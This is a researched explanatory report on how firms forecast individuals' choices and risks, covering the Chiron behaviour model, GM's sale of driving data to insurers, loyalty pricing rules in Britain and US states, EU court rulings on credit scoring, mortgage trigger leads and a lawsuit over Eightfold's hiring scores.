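A newer model, Chiron, also trains on psychological measurements. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested it on answers withheld from people's records in 29 areas, mostly questionnaires. Chiron got 50.4% right, against 39% to 42% for three leading general models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In four areas left out of its prediction training, it got 39% right and the general models got 31% to 37%. Ye and colleagues did not compare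 Chiron with always guessing the most common answer to each question, so it is hard to tell how much of its score reflects knowledge of the individual. They say nobody should use Chiron for high-stakes automated decisions in hiring, credit or insurance, but they have published the model online.

### Companies that sell simulated people

Investors have put large sums into this technology. Simile, a Stanford spin-out based on Park's simulations, raised $100 million, and Aaru, a synthetic research company, has a headline valuation of $1 billion, according to Peng and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues list the claimed benefits of simulated respondents as lower costs, quicker results and availability on demand.

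There is little independent evidence on the products themselves. Peng and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that directly tested whether digital twins can stand in for people, Park's and Toubia's, and both were academic. Peng and colleagues' own study tested twins they had built from public data, not a company's product. They noted that Park's underlying data are not public, which makes that result hard to check.

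A market researcher may need to predict only a group's average answer. In Peng's study, the average of the twins' answers was about as close to the true average as a survey of ten people would be. That might be accurate enough for a rough first look at a new product, but an average would not help an insurer choose which customer gets a discount. For that, the insurer would probably start from the records it already has. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research lacks twins built from existing data of this kind, such as customer databases and loyalty schemes.

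### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to institutions using machine learning to predict a person's future and acting on the prediction, as in decisions about bail, hiring, loans and child protection. Its review of 387 reports, articles and other texts found recurring flaws that better technology would not easily fix. For example, some social outcomes are hard to predict, and the people a model scores may differ from those in its training data. Accuracy can also vary between groups, and people often have no good way to contest a score. The paper concludes that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

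Critics argue that predictive systems are not as accurate, fair and efficient as their developers claim. A firm that buys a forecast of someone's choices may simply want to make more money, in which case the forecast only has to be better than the firm's own guess.

A forecast can be wrong about most of the people it flags and still be profitable to use, as the insurer with 1,000 drivers shows. Suppose each customer the insurer keeps is worth $400, and a $50 discount would persuade half of those planning to leave to stay. If the insurer offers the discount to 100 drivers at random, it keeps 5 of the 10 who would have left, which is worth $2,000. But 95 drivers renew at the lower price, which costs $4,750, so the insurer would do better to offer nothing. If it offers the discount to the 100 flagged drivers instead, it keeps 15 of the 30 who would have left, worth $6,000, and gives up $4,250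 on the 85 who renew. It gains $1,750, even though 70 of the 100 flagged drivers were not planning to leave.

One of Wang and colleagues' objections does threaten this profit. A forecast of who will leave does not show whom a discount would keep. If the discount keeps fewer than 10 of the 30 drivers who would have left, the insurer loses money. The insurer can test whether the discount keeps enough drivers by withholding it from some flagged drivers at random and comparing how many leave in each group.

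An insurer can average its mistakes over 1,000 drivers, but each driver has only her own renewal. Averaging therefore explains why firms buy imprecise forecasts, but it does not make the decisions legitimate. Peng and colleagues also found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so if insurers used them to set prices, poorer customers would be more likely to get an offer based on a wrong estimate.

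## Insurers: driving records and forecasts of who will not switch

Car insurers can forecast both a customer's risk and her choices, but regulators treat the two kinds of forecast differently. They mostly let insurers base prices on a record of how she drives if she has agreed to share it, while Britain and many US states restrict prices based on how unlikely she is to switch insurers.

Usage-based insurance is priced from driving data, which can come from a phone app, a device plugged into the car or the car itself. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (2021) divides these policies into two broad groups: those that depend on how a person drives, such as her speed through a turn, and those that depend on how far she drives.

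### How General Motors' data reached insurers

General Motors launched OnStar in 1996 to connect drivers with a person who could send help. From the 2015 model year, some of its cars had a 4G connection and could send far more data. The FTC's *Complaint* against GM traces where the data went. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them.

Most owners signed up at the dealership through a series of screens. One screen offered alerts about the car, such as low tyre pressure, together with OnStar Smart Driver, which tracked their driving. A single button accepted both, so owners could not get the alerts without the tracking. The final summary listed the alerts but not Smart Driver. Owners who tried to decline OnStar altogether saw a warning that they would lose automatic crash response and emergency services. GM presented Smart Driver like a game, with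 badges and "streaks" for good driving.

Once an owner had enrolled, software in her car started with the ignition and recorded certain events, including hard braking, hard acceleration and speeds over 80 miles per hour. Each record included the time, the place and the car's unique vehicle identification number. When she switched off the engine, the car sent the records to GM, which passed some of them on to its data buyers.

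Two of those buyers supplied insurers. Verisk had a contract from December 2016, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another data company, had one from August 2019. Both used the vehicle number to match events to a named customer and compiled consumer reports that typically covered six months of driving. LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time, and some drivers found hundreds of entries. According to the FTC, insurers used these reports to refuse or cancel policies and to raise premiums.

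Many drivers discovered the reports only when their insurer sent the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires after an unfavourable decision. One told GM's customer service, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

GM also sold a separate stream of location data to Wejo, a British data company, and later to Jacobs, a consulting firm that bought Wejo's assets. Cars sent the data every three seconds, and it could be precise to about 4.5 inches. The stream eventually covered about nine million vehicles. Both companies licensed it for uses such as planning roads, choosing shop locations and measuring billboard audiences. The complaint does not connect this stream to insurance, although the driving events that LexisNexis received also included locations.

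The vehicle number identifies the car, not the driver, so a husband's hard braking could end up in his wife's report. The complaint gives no figure for how many drivers paid more or by how much. Hetzner (2025) pointed out in *Caught secretly selling car owners’ driving data* that the same data could in theory lower a premium, so some drivers may have paid less.

GM ended both contracts in March 2024, the month the New York Times exposed the sales, and closed Smart Driver that June. In *GM reaches settlement agreement with FTC on Smart Driver* (2025), the company said it had created the feature to promote safer driving and ended it because of customer feedback.

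### The five-year ban and the insurers' objection

The FTC proposed a settlement with GM in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its two Republican commissioners were absent from the vote, and The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* warned that a new Republican majority might drop it. The agency, by then chaired by one of those two commissioners, finalised the order in January 2026 by a vote of two to none.

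The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars GM for five years from disclosing location or driving behaviour data to any consumer reporting agency, even if the driver consents. For twenty years, GM must get a driver's consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions for emergencies and some other purposes. To get consent, GM has to explain what it will collect, why, and who will receive it, in a notice separate from its privacy policy. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, which rules out a shared button like the one for Smart Driver. GM also may not make a product worse because a customer refuses, unless the product cannot work without the data.

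Drivers got no money from the settlement. When one commenter asked for some, the FTC (2026) replied that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* prevented it from obtaining any in this case. Another commenter objected that companies sell people's data without paying them. The agency answered that drivers could now opt out of most of the collection, though this gives them no share of the proceeds.

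The insurance and data industries asked the FTC to remove the five-year ban. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association argued that the ban would harm consumers, limit competition in usage-based insurance and burden smaller insurers. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents consumer reporting agencies, said that a ban on disclosure to those agencies would deprive drivers of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC kept the ban, saying that GM's misrepresentations justified it and that GM owners who wanted a discount could still send their driving data directly to their insurer through an app or a device.

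That reply covers the careful driver who wants a discount from her present insurer, but it is a weaker answer to the point about competition. A large insurer can afford its own app, while a small one may depend on an exchange such as Verisk's. Data sent directly to an insurer also stay there, so a rival has to quote without them or start monitoring the driver afresh. In the model by Rhodes and Zhou described earlier, buyers can do worse when only one seller is well informed. The industry's argument about legal rights is weaker, because a driver doesn't need to inspect or correct a report that nobody compiles. The ban applies only to GM and ends in 2031, after which GM can supply the agencies again if drivers agree.

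### Allstate, Arity and the tracking of phones

Insurers can collect driving data through phone apps, without a carmaker's help. Arity, a data company founded by Allstate, writes software that other companies build into their apps. Texas sued both firms in January 2025, and WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state attorney general. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), the state alleged that the firms had collected location data from more than 45 million people, that Allstate would use the data in its own underwriting, and that the firms also sold it to other insurers.

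The case has stalled over where Texas may bring it. In April 2025 a trial judge held that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate Corporation or the Arity company named in the suit, neither of which is based in the state (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). The appeals court heard arguments in May 2026, and the justices appeared divided (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

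A private lawsuit in Chicago has got further. Thirty-nine people with car insurance say that Arity's software tracked them through apps such as Life360, which families use to see where their members are, and GasBuddy, which finds cheap petrol. In March 2026 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed three of their 38 claims and let the rest proceed. He had to treat the allegations as true at this stage, so his ruling does not establish that they are. Keller Rohrback, a law firm representing the plaintiffs, says on its *Allstate Driving Data Privacy Litigation* page that the defendants have answered the complaint but the court has set no trial date.

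The plaintiffs allege that the software could not reliably tell whether a phone's owner was driving, so it recorded trips the owner took as a passenger in a bus, a taxi or a friend's car as the owner's driving. If that is true, someone whose taxi driver brakes hard could look like a bad driver. The judge let the plaintiffs try to prove that Arity broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act by reporting their driving inaccurately.

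Harm is harder to show. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* reports that the judge agreed the complaint gives no premiums from before or after the alleged use of the data. Allstate says people share their data only after "a clear notice and explicit opt-in process" and that sharing it can get them personalised insurance rates, according to KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*.

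### What monitoring does for drivers

The best evidence for the industry's side comes from a programme that drivers joined knowingly. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large US car insurer that offered customers a possible discount on later premiums if they accepted a short period of tracking. The paper uses the insurer's records and the prices its competitors would have charged.

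Safer drivers were more likely to sign up. Those who did also drove about 30% more safely while the insurer monitored them, judging by how their claims changed once monitoring stopped. Monitoring therefore prevented some crashes as well as sorting drivers by risk, and fewer crashes meant a larger surplus for the insurer and its customers to divide. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the programme raised both profits and total welfare.

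But many people disliked being monitored, or at least did not sign up for it, so the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them. When Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that made the insurer share its monitoring data with rivals, the insurer had less reason to pay for the data, monitored fewer people and left customers worse off. GM, by contrast, was going to collect the data anyway and paid drivers nothing.

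Consent matters for safety as well as privacy, because secrecy removes much of the safety gain from pricing insurance on driving. A driver who doesn't know that her insurer will see her hard braking has no financial reason to brake more gently. She might do so to earn a badge in Smart Driver, but the price of her insurance can't influence her until the bill arrives.

### How an insurer prices loyalty

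An insurer that knows a driver's expected cost can still charge her more than another driver who costs the same. The industry calls one way of doing this price optimisation. The insurer estimates the chance that a customer will renew at each of several prices and picks the price with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = (price − cost) × chance of renewal at that price

Suppose two drivers each cost an insurer $1,000 a year in claims and expenses. One compares quotes every year and the other hardly ever does. The insurer's retention model produces these estimates:

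| Renewal price | Shopper renews | Expected gain | Loyal driver renews | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 80% | $80 | 95% | $95 |
| $1,200 | 35% | $70 | 90% | $180 |
| $1,300 | 10% | $30 | 80% | $240 |
| $1,400 | 2% | $8 | 50% | $200 |

The insurer does best by offering the shopper $1,100 and the loyal driver $1,300. The loyal driver pays $200 more for the same risk because she is less likely to leave. A fuller calculation also counts profits from later years, which give the insurer a reason to sell a first policy cheaply, even at a loss, to someone who may stay.

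Requiring a single price for everyone would help loyal customers only if the insurer needs the business of shoppers, who are ready to switch. If it has as many shoppers as loyal customers, its best single price is $1,300, so the loyal driver saves nothing and the shoppers pay $200 more. With three shoppers for every loyal customer, its best single price is $1,200, so the loyal driver saves $100 and each shopper who stays pays $100 more.

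### Britain's ban on charging for loyalty

British insurers did this on a large scale. In September 2020 their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published *General Insurance Pricing Practices*, the final report of its study of home and motor insurance. The FCA found that insurers tended to raise the premium at each renewal, a practice known as price walking, and aimed the increases at people they expected to stay.

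New motor customers paid an average of £285, while those who had been with their insurer for more than five years paid £370. For home insurance covering both building and contents, the averages were £130 and £238. These gaps could partly reflect differences in risk, since people who stay for years may own different cars and houses from people who switch. The FCA allowed for this in its main estimate, which was that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion in total by paying the average for their risk.

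Insurers competed hard for people who were switching, and used some of the profits from loyal customers to offer switchers low first-year prices. Someone who switched every year could save a lot, and the FCA acknowledged that its remedy would end some of the cheapest deals.

Since 1 January 2022, an insurer renewing a home or motor policy in Britain may not quote more than it would charge an equivalent new customer who bought through the same channel, such as its website or a particular broker. The FCA expected the rules to save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. In the worked example, the rule would tie the loyal driver's price to the price for new customers, most of whom have just compared quotes. This gives the insurer a reason to keep that price down, which it would not have if the rule only required it to treat existing customers equally.

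In a 2025 evaluation, the FCA found that its rules had greatly reduced price walking. Their effect on overall premiums is harder to isolate because repair costs rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, pushing up motor premiums for both new and existing customers.

The ban also leaves the forecasts legal. A British insurer may still estimate which customers will leave and offer them a discount below the new-customer price. The Burning Cost blog describes renewals as now working this way. A loyal customer may therefore still pay more than a neighbour whom the insurer expects to lose, though she no longer pays more than a new customer would.

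### State bulletins and Allstate's plan for Maryland

American states reached a similar position through an older rule. Their insurance laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and regulators usually interpret the ban on unfair discrimination to mean that people with the same expected costs should pay the same. In October 2014 Maryland's insurance regulator told companies in a bulletin that price optimisation broke this rule. California followed in February 2015 with a notice that covered any method that considered a person's or group's "willingness to pay a higher premium". More than a dozen other states issued similar notices.

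In a 2015 white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, recommended that insurers not adjust a person's premium based on her sensitivity to price, her tendency to shop around, her likelihood of renewing or her tendency to complain. Insurers could still limit how fast premiums changed when they introduced a new rating plan, so that customers did not face sudden jumps.

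Such limits can conceal a forecast of choice, as an Allstate plan for Maryland showed. In 2013 Allstate told the state's regulator that its prices no longer matched its customers' risk. It proposed to move each customer's price gradually towards the correct one, at a speed that depended partly on how likely the customer was to stay. The regulator rejected the plan as discriminatory, so it never took effect there.

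The rejected filing contained figures for about 93,000 policyholders. Reporters from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed the figures with Consumer Reports and published the results as *Suckers List* in 2020. Among customers whose premiums were too low for their risk, the plan would have raised premiums by up to 20% for those who already paid the most and by no more than about 5% for the others. Thousands of customers who were paying too much and were due a substantial reduction would have had their premiums cut by less than half of 1%.

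The reporters could see the prices but not the retention model behind them, so they could not tell why the largest increases fell on the biggest spenders. People who already paid high premiums may have shown that they did not shop around much. Allstate defended its rating plans by saying that they complied with state law. Every adjustment started from a real difference in risk, so the plan looked like ordinary insurance pricing until somebody compared the sizes of the adjustments.

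### Why regulators accept one forecast and restrict the other

The usual legal reason in the United States for treating the two forecasts differently is that a forecast of risk tracks cost and a forecast of loyalty does not. This explains the rule but does not fully justify it, since airlines and hotels also charge customers different prices for reasons that have little to do with cost. Car insurance differs because the law requires most drivers to buy it. They can refuse one insurer's price but cannot leave the market, so the people who pay most are those who find comparing quotes hardest or most tiresome.

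The two forecasts also give drivers different incentives. A driver can lower her predicted risk, and so her premium, by driving more carefully, which also makes other people safer. To lower the extra amount she pays for being unlikely to switch, she has to spend time on comparison sites or persuade the insurer that she is about to leave. Her shopping around puts some downward pressure on prices, but much of the effort only moves money from the insurer to her.

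Consent also works better for driving data than for data on how often customers shop around. A careful driver may gain by sharing her record, and in Jin and Vasserman's study such drivers were the most likely to volunteer. If an insurer asked permission to see how often its customers shopped around, the frequent shoppers would agree and those who refused would pay more, like the silent buyers in the model by Ali and colleagues.

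The rules make the contrast look sharper than it is. If most careful drivers shared their data, an insurer could treat a refusal to be monitored as a sign of bad driving, which would make consent less voluntary. Insurers that price on driving can also charge people for things they can't easily change. The companies that bought GM's data received records of late-night driving, which may well predict crashes, but a nurse who works nights can't easily avoid it. Regulators who accept forecasts of risk accept this because they think somebody has to pay for the extra crashes.

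The British and American approaches differ most in enforcement. A state regulator has to find the forecast of choice inside a rating plan, which can be hard when the plan also adjusts for risk, as Allstate's filing shows. The FCA can compare the prices an insurer charges an existing customer and an identical new one, without knowing what any model predicts. This test misses discrimination that affects both equally. For example, an insurer could charge more to both new and existing customers who have a trait associated with not shopping around.

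The state bulletins govern rates but not marketing, so they do not prevent an insurer from choosing which customers to tell about a discount by forecasting who will leave.

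## Lenders: credit scores and news of a loan application

A borrower with a poor credit score may get no loan at all, whereas a poor driving record usually just makes insurance more expensive. Often one company calculates the score and another turns the borrower down. In a German case, the European Union's highest court had to determine which of them makes the decision.

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders an estimate of the probability that a person will repay. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method, but withheld the factors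 and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The article applies if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

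Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court held that the word was broad enough to cover calculating a probability. As for the effect on OQ, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, borrowers would have been left without an explanation. The duty to explain the decision would have fallen on the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA reached the score. SCHUFA does know, but would have had no such duty. Applicants to American colleges that buy scores without knowing the methods behind them are in much the same position.

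Because a score of this kind is a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if the borrower never complains. The exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the borrower ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Germany's scoring law was a valid authorisation, so the ruling did not abolish credit scoring or get OQ her loan. The judges had serious doubts about the law, because it regulates how companies use scores but not how they create them.

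Under the "draws strongly" test, a score might no longer count as a decision if a bank had an employee review it alongside other evidence. The judgment doesn't specify how often the employee would have to disagree with the score for the review to be genuine. It also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the scores, which SCHUFA may not be able to check.

The reasoning could extend to forecasts of choice. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predictions of a person's preferences and behaviour, not only of whether she will repay. If a lender bought an estimate of the highest interest rate a borrower would accept, and software set her rate mainly from that estimate, the estimate might count as a decision too. But the Court has not ruled on such a case, and a lender could argue that a slightly higher rate does not significantly affect anyone.

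### What the scorer has to explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU set out what she could demand to know.

The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including a score, indicated that she had very good credit standing, yet the assessment used by the phone company treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her a proper explanation. The company provided nothing further, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision said it was satisfied. CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert. The expert said that to check the company's account, CK needed the formula, the value she had received for each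 factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a scored person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. For example, a company that scores borrowers for a lender might tell a borrower that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for two more years. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment it sent to the phone company differed from the one it showed CK.

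If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a blanket exception. The person still can't check whatever is withheld and has to trust the authority or court to do so.

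Such an explanation would be even more useful to someone whose choices are being forecast. A borrower who learns that her address lowered her score can do little about it before her next application. If she learned that a lender would have offered a lower rate had she seemed more likely to compare offers, she could compare some. But she has a right to an explanation only if an automated decision significantly affects her, so a lender that uses the forecast only to advise its sales staff may have to tell her much less. The right can also be slow to enforce. In CK's case, the ruling came more than five years after she had won in Austria.

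### The proposal to change Article 22

Article 22 still applies in its original form, but the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. At present, a rejected borrower can argue that automation was not necessary for her contract because a loan officer could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have decided would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). The Commission argues that companies need more legal certainty (reproduced in Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026).

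That would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use. Predictors might benefit too, because the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller" and does not specify that the controller must be the company that calculated the score. The SCHUFA judgment did not examine that possibility. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from the Court's reading of it as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

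National governments seem to have resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the change appeared to have been dropped from the text they were discussing early in the year. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* does not mention Article 22 among the main points, so it is unclear whether the October text also omits the change. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides will then negotiate.

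The package could also weaken the right that CK used. Turki reports that companies might be able to resist a request for personal data made for a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A borrower who wants her score explained so that she can sue a lender might meet the same objection. The governments' narrower February draft would let a company refuse if it could show that the request was abusive.

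### Borrowers who don't shop around

A credit score is supposed to affect the price of a loan because riskier borrowers cost lenders more. To find out whether lenders also charge for a borrower's reluctance to shop around, researchers have to compare borrowers who carry the same risk. They can do this with American mortgages because lenders sell many of them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that guarantee the loans against default. The companies charge the lender for the guarantee according to a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. A lender therefore pays the same to cover the credit risk of two borrowers in the same cell of the grid.

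*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, compared interest rates within the cells. In the 2019 working version, Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points is about $237 in the first year. The version published in 2022, which also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, estimated the total cost to these borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

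Bartlett and colleagues suggested that lenders may charge more where they face little competition, or to people they expect to shop less. Their figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the data include what borrowers paid but not how many lenders they approached. If the prejudice of loan officers were the only cause, the gap should disappear at online lenders, where software sets the rate. In the working version of the paper, the gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders, and in the published version it was similar to other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A pricing model could produce such a gap without any data on race, by charging more in neighbourhoods where people tend to accept the first offer.

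Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) gave a different explanation in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* American borrowers can buy discount points, an upfront payment to the lender in return for a lower interest rate. In a sample of federally insured loans, Bhutta and Hizmo found that differences in points offset racial gaps in rates. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose a higher rate and a smaller upfront payment. A gap in rates alone is therefore weak evidence that a lender singled anyone out.

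Studies that measure shopping show its link to price more clearly. In *Paying Too Much?* (2020), Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo compared similar borrowers who took out identical loans in the same place on the same day. The borrower at the 90th percentile paid a rate 54 basis points higher than the one at the 10th, equivalent to about $6,500 upfront on an average loan. In survey data, people who shopped more and knew more about mortgages got lower rates. But that would happen even if every lender charged all its customers the same rate, because people who compare lenders are more likely to find a cheap one.

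The best evidence that lenders themselves adjust the price comes from Canada, where borrowers negotiate their rates and government-backed insurance protects lenders from default on many loans. *Search Frictions and Market Power in Negotiated-Price Markets* (Allen, Clark and Houde, 2019) models a borrower whose own bank makes the first offer. She can accept it or seek others, so the bank can quote a rate that people who dislike searching will take. The paper estimates that the difficulty of searching costs borrowers an average of $12 a month. About 28% of that, or $3.40, comes from banks charging different people different prices, and half is the cost of searching. These amounts depend on the model and are small for each borrower. A bank also doesn't need to buy a forecast to price this way, since it can learn a good deal from how a customer reacts to its first quote.

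A borrower who applies to many lenders may be in a weak bargaining position. Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues (2024) found in *Searching for Approval* that Americans who searched the most got more expensive mortgages than those who searched less. Many kept applying because lenders had turned them down. A long list of recent applications is therefore ambiguous to a lender, just as frequent switching is to a car insurer.

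### News of an application for sale

A mortgage lender normally asks a credit bureau for a report on each applicant, so the bureau learns who is looking for a loan. For years, American bureaus sold that news to rival lenders, often within a day. The industry calls it a trigger lead. It is a simple forecast of the applicant's choice, because someone who has just applied for a mortgage will probably take one soon, but it doesn't reveal the highest rate she would accept.

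The Fair Credit Reporting Act allowed these sales under its rules on prescreening, which let a lender buy a list of people who meet its criteria if it makes each of them a firm offer of credit. People could opt out, but many learned of the lists only when the calls began. Some complained of dozens of calls in a day, including some from callers who seemed to work for the lender they had applied to.

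Congress responded with the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which President Trump signed on 5 September 2025 and which took effect in early March 2026. A bureau may now sell a mortgage trigger lead only to a company that will make the borrower a firm offer. The company must also have her authorisation, have made her current mortgage, collect her payments on it, or be a bank or credit union where she holds an account. The Act doesn't cover applications for other kinds of credit, such as car loans.

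The old system could help borrowers find cheaper loans. Suppose a lender quotes a borrower 6.75% on a 30-year loan of $300,000, and a rival she has never heard of would offer 6.5%. The rival's loan would save her about $50 a month, but without the lead the rival doesn't know she is looking. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade group, campaigned for the new law. Lenders that lose customers to rivals' calls had a commercial reason to support it, as well as concern for their customers' privacy.

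In the models of competing sellers described earlier, buyers can gain when every seller has the same forecast and do worse when only some have it. The Act moves mortgages towards the second case, because a borrower's current lender and her bank can still learn that she is shopping, while other lenders need her permission. Her current lender and bank are also the most likely to know her income and payment history. In the Canadian study, banks with many existing customers had margins 70% higher than banks with few, largely because of customer loyalty. A borrower can partly offset this advantage by applying to several lenders herself, but the borrowers who pay the most don't do this.

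Whether the borrower benefits when rival lenders get the lead also depends on what they do with it. An offer is useful if it is binding, arrives before she has committed and is easy to compare with the one she has. If she gets forty sales calls, she may just stop answering the phone, and then her first lender has no reason to improve its quote. But if that lender expects several serious rivals to see the lead, it may offer a better rate from the start, which helps her even if she answers none of the calls.

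## Employers: scores of job applicants and forecasts of resignation

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied through PayPal's website for two senior product manager jobs, on pages whose web address included "eightfold.ai/careers". She got no interview for either.

The next month Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software company that says a third of the Fortune 500 use its technology, according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. They allege that Eightfold secretly scored them for employers, and that the scores were consumer reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitled them to see and dispute. No court has yet tested these claims. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting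 Act*, filed by their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, takes much of its description of the product from Eightfold's marketing, privacy policy and patent.

### What the score allegedly predicts

According to the complaint, Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, for the job she wants. Recruiters see the applications in ranked order and often discard those near the bottom unread. The software compares the applicant's résumé with the job description. It then estimates how well her skills, seniority and past employers fit the job, and how closely she resembles people who have done it well. A final model combines these estimates into a "likelihood of success".

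Eightfold trained that model on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, which its marketing says include who got interviews, offers or jobs. A model trained on those outcomes learns what employers decided, not how well the people they hired did the work, so "success" may mostly mean getting hired.

The score includes a forecast of the applicant's choice, which the complaint calls "hireability", the likelihood that she would join a company like the one hiring. Suppose an employer has time for one more interview. The first candidate has a 60% chance of being suitable and a 30% chance of accepting an offer, so interviewing her has an 18% chance of producing a good hire. For the second candidate, the chances are 40% and 80%, which gives 32%, so she gets the interview. The first candidate may badly want the job for a reason that appears in no record, such as a plan to move closer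 to her parents, but the employer never asks her. The complaint doesn't specify how much hireability counts toward the score, so it may matter much less in practice than in this example.

Kistler and Bhaumik also allege that Eightfold uses data from outside the application, including sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, where programmers publish code, and its own store of more than a billion people's profiles. The privacy policy quoted in the complaint covers inferences about an applicant's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the alleged labels include "team player" and "introvert".

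The evidence is weaker for the most intrusive data on the list, such as location and device activity. Kistler alleges "upon information and belief" that Eightfold used these data to score her, which means she believes it did but has no direct proof. She says nobody ever showed her a report, so she would have had little way to get any.

### Eightfold's defence

If the Match Score is a consumer report, the Act's employment rules apply, which are stricter than its general ones. An employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get her authorisation. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to correct mistakes. That copy would presumably include her score, which an agency could otherwise withhold.

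In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software employers build into their own systems for internal use and that it is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July, it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

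The two sides disagree about the facts as well as the law. If PayPal ran an applicant's résumé through a program that used no other data, the result would look like PayPal's own analysis, which the Act does not regulate. If the program added what Eightfold had found about her on GitHub, Eightfold would look more like a traditional background-check firm. A program that uses only her résumé but was trained to score résumés on data about other employers' applicants is harder to classify, because it adds no outside facts about her, yet PayPal could not have produced the same score from its own records.

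In a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for employment decisions, the CFPB said a vendor could be a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if it used data from other employers or public sources to generate scores, or collected consumer data to train the algorithm that produces them. On that reading, the Act might cover almost any company that trains a scoring model on personal data and sells the scores to employers.

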